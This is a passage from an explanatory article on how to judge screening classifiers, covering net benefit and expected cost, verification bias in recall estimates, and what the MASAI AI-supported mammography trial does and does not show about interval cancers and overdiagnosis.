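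Expected cost is a related measure that handles calibration differently. It is the sum of missed cases and false alarms, each weighted by its harm. If a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the totals are 5,600 for A, 4,100 for B and 5,900 for C. B is the best and C the worst, as with net benefit at a threshold of 10%.

Net benefit and expected cost can differ when a model predicts risks. With net benefit, researchers flag everyone whose predicted risk is at least t. With expected cost, they choose the threshold that gives the lowest cost. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues found that the lowest-cost threshold was 6%, even though the costs implied a t of 10%. The lower threshold makes sense because the model understated risk. Expected cost therefore suits a programme that will choose its threshold using local data, while net benefit suits one that will apply t directly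 to the predicted risks.

Some screening software gives scores that are not meant as probabilities, such as CAD4TB's 0 to 100 score for tuberculosis. A screening programme can still use net benefit by treating each possible threshold as a separate classifier, as with A, B and C, and counting its true positives and false alarms.

### What if prevalence differs between sites?

Net benefit depends on prevalence, so a figure from one hospital may not apply at another. The programme can recalculate it from recall and specificity:

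net benefit = recall × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t / (1 − t)

The best classifier may change as a result. Rule D in the earlier example has 90% recall and 90% specificity, and rule E has 60% and 99%. At a threshold of 10%, D has the higher net benefit if prevalence is above about 3.2%, and E if it is lower. This is the right point to switch because a 10% threshold accepts up to nine extra false alarms for each extra case found, and D exceeds that limit at lower prevalences. E has the higher F1 until prevalence reaches about 15%, so choosing by F1 at 5% prevalence would select E even though D gives only about six extra false alarms per extra case.

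Predicted risks also need correcting when the disease is more or less common among the people screened than in the training data. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, describe how to do this by multiplying the odds. Suppose half the people in the training data were ill, but only 1% of those screened are. A predicted risk of 50% then corresponds to a real risk of 1%. To call back people with a real risk of 10% or more, the programme would have to set the threshold at a predicted risk of about 92%. A threshold of 10% would flag people with a real risk as low as about 0.1%.

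Both of these can fail if the screened cases are milder, as can the earlier correction for enriched test sets. The programme then needs to test the classifier on its own population.

### How large a difference matters?

Differences in net benefit look tiny in screening because net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence. At a threshold of 10%, B's net benefit is 0.0054 and C's is 0.0034. The difference of 0.002 is worth having because, per 100,000 people, it is equivalent to finding 200 more cases with no extra false alarms, or to giving 1,800 fewer false alarms while finding the same number of cases.

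In principle, any improvement in net benefit is worth having if it adds no expense or burden. If a better model needs an extra test, the programme can work out how many people would have to take that test for each extra case found. *Reporting and interpreting decision curve analysis* (2018) gives an example in which adding an ultrasound scan to a prostate cancer model raised net benefit by 0.0114. Dividing 1 by 0.0114 gives 88 scans for each additional high-grade cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost and discomfort of the scan.

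Researchers disagree about how much statistical uncertainty should affect the choice. In the 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues compare it to choosing between two bus routes. They argue that a traveler should take the route with the shorter average time, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, for example as a band around the curve.

The bus argument is sound when two classifiers cost the same and the programme has to choose one now. It is weaker when the new classifier would replace a system that already works, because switching costs money and the apparent gain may be due to chance. A programme may also be able to wait for more data, which a person at a bus stop usually cannot do.

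### What should a study report?

The 2025 guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, calls four things essential:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the disease

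Developers can use AUROC and the calibration plot to see what needs improving in a model, and a health service can use net benefit to decide whether to use it. Van Calster and colleagues say researchers may also report recall together with specificity, or precision together with negative predictive value, as descriptive measures.

The guidance is for models that predict a probability. A programme cannot draw a calibration plot from a radiologist's decisions or from the yes-or-no answers that most entrants submitted to the RSNA competition. It can still calculate their net benefit, which requires only the numbers of true positives, false alarms and people tested.

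Van Calster and colleagues' guidance does not cover lesion detection, for which they refer readers to Metrics Reloaded, a set of recommendations published in 2024 for validating image-analysis software. The two sets of guidance therefore differ partly in the tasks they address. Developers of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms may need both image-analysis measures, to check whether the marks are in the right places, and net benefit, to judge which women the programme should call back.

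## Can recall be measured, and does a better score mean better health?

Researchers can measure recall, but only by testing or following people whom the classifier cleared. The figure therefore comes late and often depends on an assumption about people nobody tested. A better score does not guarantee better health. In the MASAI trial, AI support raised both precision and recall, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers, and its effect on deaths is unknown.

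### Why precision is known first

A screening programme gives follow-up tests to the people it flags, so it can calculate its precision once those results are in, usually within weeks or months. To calculate recall, it also needs the number of people with the disease whom it cleared, but it doesn't give follow-up tests to the people it clears.

The last women in the MASAI trial had their mammograms in December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported precision for the whole trial in February 2025, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Measuring recall required two years of follow-up, plus about six months for the cancer registry to record every case, and the result was published in January 2026.

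This probably makes precision the easier headline number for a working programme, though that is inferred from the timing, not a research finding. For a classifier still in development, recall is just as quick to calculate, because the developer already knows who in the test set has the disease. But recall measured this way may be too high. Galleri's recall, for example, was 51.5% in people with a known diagnosis and 30.7% in the NHS-Galleri trial.

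A programme can find out which of two classifiers has the higher recall without the wait. It can run both on the same people, a design that *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes as common in cancer screening. It then tests everyone whom either one flags. If one finds 90 cases and the other 75, the first has 1.2 times the recall of the second, however many cases both missed. The recalls themselves would still be unknown, and could be 90% and 75% or 48% and 40%.

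### How untested negatives inflate recall

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
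|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling both groups up to include everyone scanned gives 67 of 117 cancers caught, a recall of 57%. Precision is 67% either way, because it is calculated only from people with abnormal scans.

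The correction assumes that the 40 people with normal scans who had a biopsy were typical of all 400. If doctors chose them because they had symptoms, cancer was probably less common among the other 360, which would make the true recall higher than 57%.

The corrected figure can also change greatly with only a few cases. If two of those 40 people had cancer instead of five, recall would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer. The study reported 100% recall after correction, but only 122 of the 435 women had the definitive examination. A single missed case would have lowered recall to 70%.

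Missed cases are even harder to find in screening. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, there are 10 missed cases among 9,415 negatives, so testing 1,000 of the negatives at random would find about one. The true recall is 90%, but the estimate would be 100% if the sample contained no missed cases, which would happen about a third of the time. If it contained two, the estimate would be 83%.

### How one assumption changed a tuberculosis result

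In their Ugandan study, Sung and colleagues wanted to test people with nearly normal X-rays, whom most studies leave out. The software's manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for most of the study the team asked everyone who scored at least 0.1 for a sputum sample. Even so, 43,886 of the 52,835 people screened (83%) scored below 0.1, and the team had to assume how many of them had tuberculosis.

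Their main estimate was 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study in which everyone had a sputum test. They also tried values up to 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence. The second column of the table is a rough calculation from the number of people with low scores.

| Assumed share with tuberculosis below 0.1 | Missed cases | Recall at 0.1 | Recall at 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 44 | 89.9% | 79.1% | 0.92 |
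| 0.3% | about 132 | 74.5% | 65.6% | 0.83 |

The study found 382 cases, so another 88 missed cases change recall substantially. They barely change specificity, which stays at about 84% at the lower threshold because so many people do not have the disease. Precision does not depend on the assumption. Of the people with a valid sputum result, 5.3% tested positive.

The 0.1% assumption has better support, since it comes from people who gave sputum regardless of their X-ray result. But 0.3% is plausible, because the team recruited partly in neighbourhoods where they believed tuberculosis was common, and 0.8% of the people tested who scored just above the cut-off had it. Testing 5,000 randomly chosen low scorers would probably show which assumption is closer, since it would find about five cases if the rate is 0.1% and 15 if it is 0.3%. That is a lot of tests for a study that ran about 7,200 in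 all, but without them nobody can say whether the software comes close to WHO's 90% minimum or falls well short.

### What do interval cancers measure?

Breast programmes cannot biopsy women with normal mammograms, so they wait and count the interval cancers. Only some of these are missed cases. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. If the proportion was similar in Sweden, better reading by radiologists could have prevented only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group. Software might catch some of the others if it can detect signs that radiologists cannot see.

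Counting interval cancers can also make recall look too high. If a radiologist misses a slow-growing cancer and the next mammogram finds it, the cancer doesn't count as an interval cancer. The longer the gap between screens, the more missed cancers have time to cause symptoms. The same readers would therefore have a lower measured recall in England, where women wait three years, than in Sweden, where they wait 18 months to two years.

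A classifier can also get better at finding the cancers that radiologists already find without getting better at finding the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial mammography model. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Developers who tested the two versions only on cancers found at screening, as the RSNA competition did, would have reported a clear gain in recall.

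### What did the MASAI trial test?

The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, and later excluded 19 of them. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more. The results come from Hernström and colleagues, Gommers and colleagues, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

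| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Mammogram readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

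AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers than standard reading, with only seven more false alarms. Its F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.38 for standard reading, and its accuracy was very slightly higher. All four headline measures favour AI-supported reading, so the trial does not help us choose between the measures.

The trial tested radiologists using the software, not a classifier alone, and the radiologists made every decision. The software gave its top score to 3,800 women. If the programme had called them all back, precision would have been at most about 11%, even if these women had accounted for every cancer in the AI group, including interval cancers. Radiologists called back only 38.9% of even the women with the very highest scores. About 15% of the call-backs in the AI group were due to symptoms that women reported, not to mammogram findings.

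The radiologists could also see the scores. Hernström and colleagues hoped that this would make them more alert when the risk was high and less inclined to call women back when it was low. The trial cannot separate any such effect from the effects of the marks or the sorting. It also cannot show how the same software would affect radiologists with different habits, such as American ones, who call back more than four times as many women.

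### What does a non-inferiority result establish?

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to many more interval cancers. The researchers set a margin of 20% in advance, so the trial would succeed if its confidence interval ruled out an increase of that size. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, whose upper end is just inside the margin. This is good evidence that the programme could cut the reading work by 44% without raising interval cancers by 20% or more.

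The trial does not establish that interval cancers fell. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes Gommers and colleagues acknowledging that the trial was "not powered to show superiority".

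Others have described the results less carefully. Lund University's headline includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. That reduction is only 11 cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fall in interval cancers of more aggressive types, from 59 to 43, could easily be due to chance too.

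The statistically significant rise in recall does not contradict this, because recall is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It therefore rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its recall would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening.

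Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, but by the end of follow-up the AI group had 420 and the control group 355. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 50.

One explanation is that AI-supported reading found cancers that will appear later in the control group. In that case, the control group's radiologists missed more cancers than were counted during follow-up, and their recall was closer to 62% than to 74%. The other explanation is that some of the extra cancers would never have appeared.

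### How does overdiagnosis raise the scores?

*Overdetection of Breast Cancer* describes two ways that overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless disease, can happen. Some cancers do not progress, and others grow so slowly that the woman dies of something else first. Pathologists often cannot tell these cancers from dangerous ones, so women receive treatment they do not need.

A person diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed her counts as a true positive. Suppose the classifier in the example of 10,000 people, which finds 90 of the 100 cases and raises 495 false alarms, also starts to flag 20 people with harmless cancers. Precision rises from 15% to 18%, recall from 90% to 92%, and F1 from 0.26 to 0.30, but none of the 20 people benefits. A classifier that doesn't flag harmless cancers scores no higher for it, because those cancers are never discovered.

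Net benefit has the same fault if researchers count every confirmed cancer as a gain. The 20 harmless cancers would then add 20 to the total, whereas counting them as false alarms at a threshold of 10% would subtract about two. Even that is probably too small a penalty, since an overdiagnosed woman goes through cancer treatment and not just a biopsy.

Nobody can observe overdiagnosis directly, because almost everyone with a diagnosis has treatment, and the estimates vary enormously:

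- Ryser and colleagues, cited in *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, put it at 15% for American women aged 50 to 74 who had a mammogram every two years. They estimated that about a third of these cancers would not have progressed.
- *Prevalence of incidental breast cancer and precursor lesions in autopsy studies* compares the lifetime risk of invasive breast cancer before and after mass screening in the United States. It gives an upper limit of about 40% of the invasive cancers found at screening.
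- *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* uses an American estimate of 31%. It calculates that 15 of every 1,000 women invited for screening every two years for 20 years would be overdiagnosed.
- *Non-progressive breast carcinomas detected at mammography screening* cites estimates from 1% to 42% for the share of detectable cancers that would never cause symptoms.

These figures vary partly because they don't all use the same denominator. The 40% figure is meant as an upper limit, since women now live longer and their risk factors have changed. The choice between 15% and 40% still matters a great deal. If 15% of the cancers found in MASAI's AI group were harmless, the share of call-backs that found a cancer worth finding was 26%, not 30.5%. If 40% were harmless, that share was 18%.

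Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, or non-invasive. Hernström and colleagues point out that low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most often linked to overdiagnosis, did not increase, and that the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, which rose from 67 to 100.

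An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may well be right for many of them, but it is too early to say how many. So far, the AI group has had 76 more cancers detected at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group. If most of the other extra detections were dangerous cancers caught early, the AI group should also have fewer cancers at its next screens.

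### Which outcomes could show that one criterion is better?

The most useful outcomes are the numbers of people who develop advanced disease, who die of it, and who are harmed by tests and treatment they did not need. Researchers should count these among everyone invited or screened, not just among people with a diagnosis. In MASAI, 22% of the cancers found at screening in the AI group were at stage II or above, compared with 29% in the control group. The number of these cancers was almost the same, 73 in the AI group and 76 in the control group. The percentage was lower in the AI group because it had more early cancers.

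Counting interval cancers as well as those found at screening gives a better early indication. In total, the AI group had 82 cancers that were larger than 2 centimetres or otherwise locally advanced, and the control group had 96. The difference favours the AI group but could easily be due to chance.

Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of MASAI's three main analyses had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. Trials of software that helps doctors spot growths during colonoscopy have a similar gap. In one, the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 40.4% to 54.8% with the software. Much of the gain was in adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, and the trial did not measure bowel cancer or deaths.

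None of the large trials described so far compared selection criteria directly. MASAI compared two ways of reading mammograms, NHS-Galleri compared a blood test with no blood test, and the National Lung Screening Trial compared CT scans with X-rays. A direct comparison would randomly assign people to classifiers, or thresholds, chosen by different criteria.

If such a trial used deaths as its outcome, it would have to be far larger than the lung trial, which needed about 53,000 people to detect a 20% fall in lung cancer deaths. Lung-RADS lowered recall on the first scan from 93.5% to 84.9%. If the benefit shrank in proportion, lung cancer deaths would fall by about 18% instead of 20%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 100 times as many people as the lung trial, or about five million.

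Researchers could randomise far fewer people by including only those whose result depends on the choice of criterion. If classifiers B and C in the earlier example are the same model with different thresholds, they give different results for only 4,800 of 100,000 people. Everyone else would get the same result from either, so including them would add cost and almost no information.

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that works much like this. It took women whose mammograms had been cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned them to have an MRI or not. Its main outcome is advanced breast cancer over 27 months, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or a cancer that has reached the lymph nodes. The trial could show whether following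 up more women prevents advanced disease, though the definition may understate the benefit, because a 16-millimetre invasive tumour found by MRI counts as advanced even if it would have been twice that size by the next mammogram.
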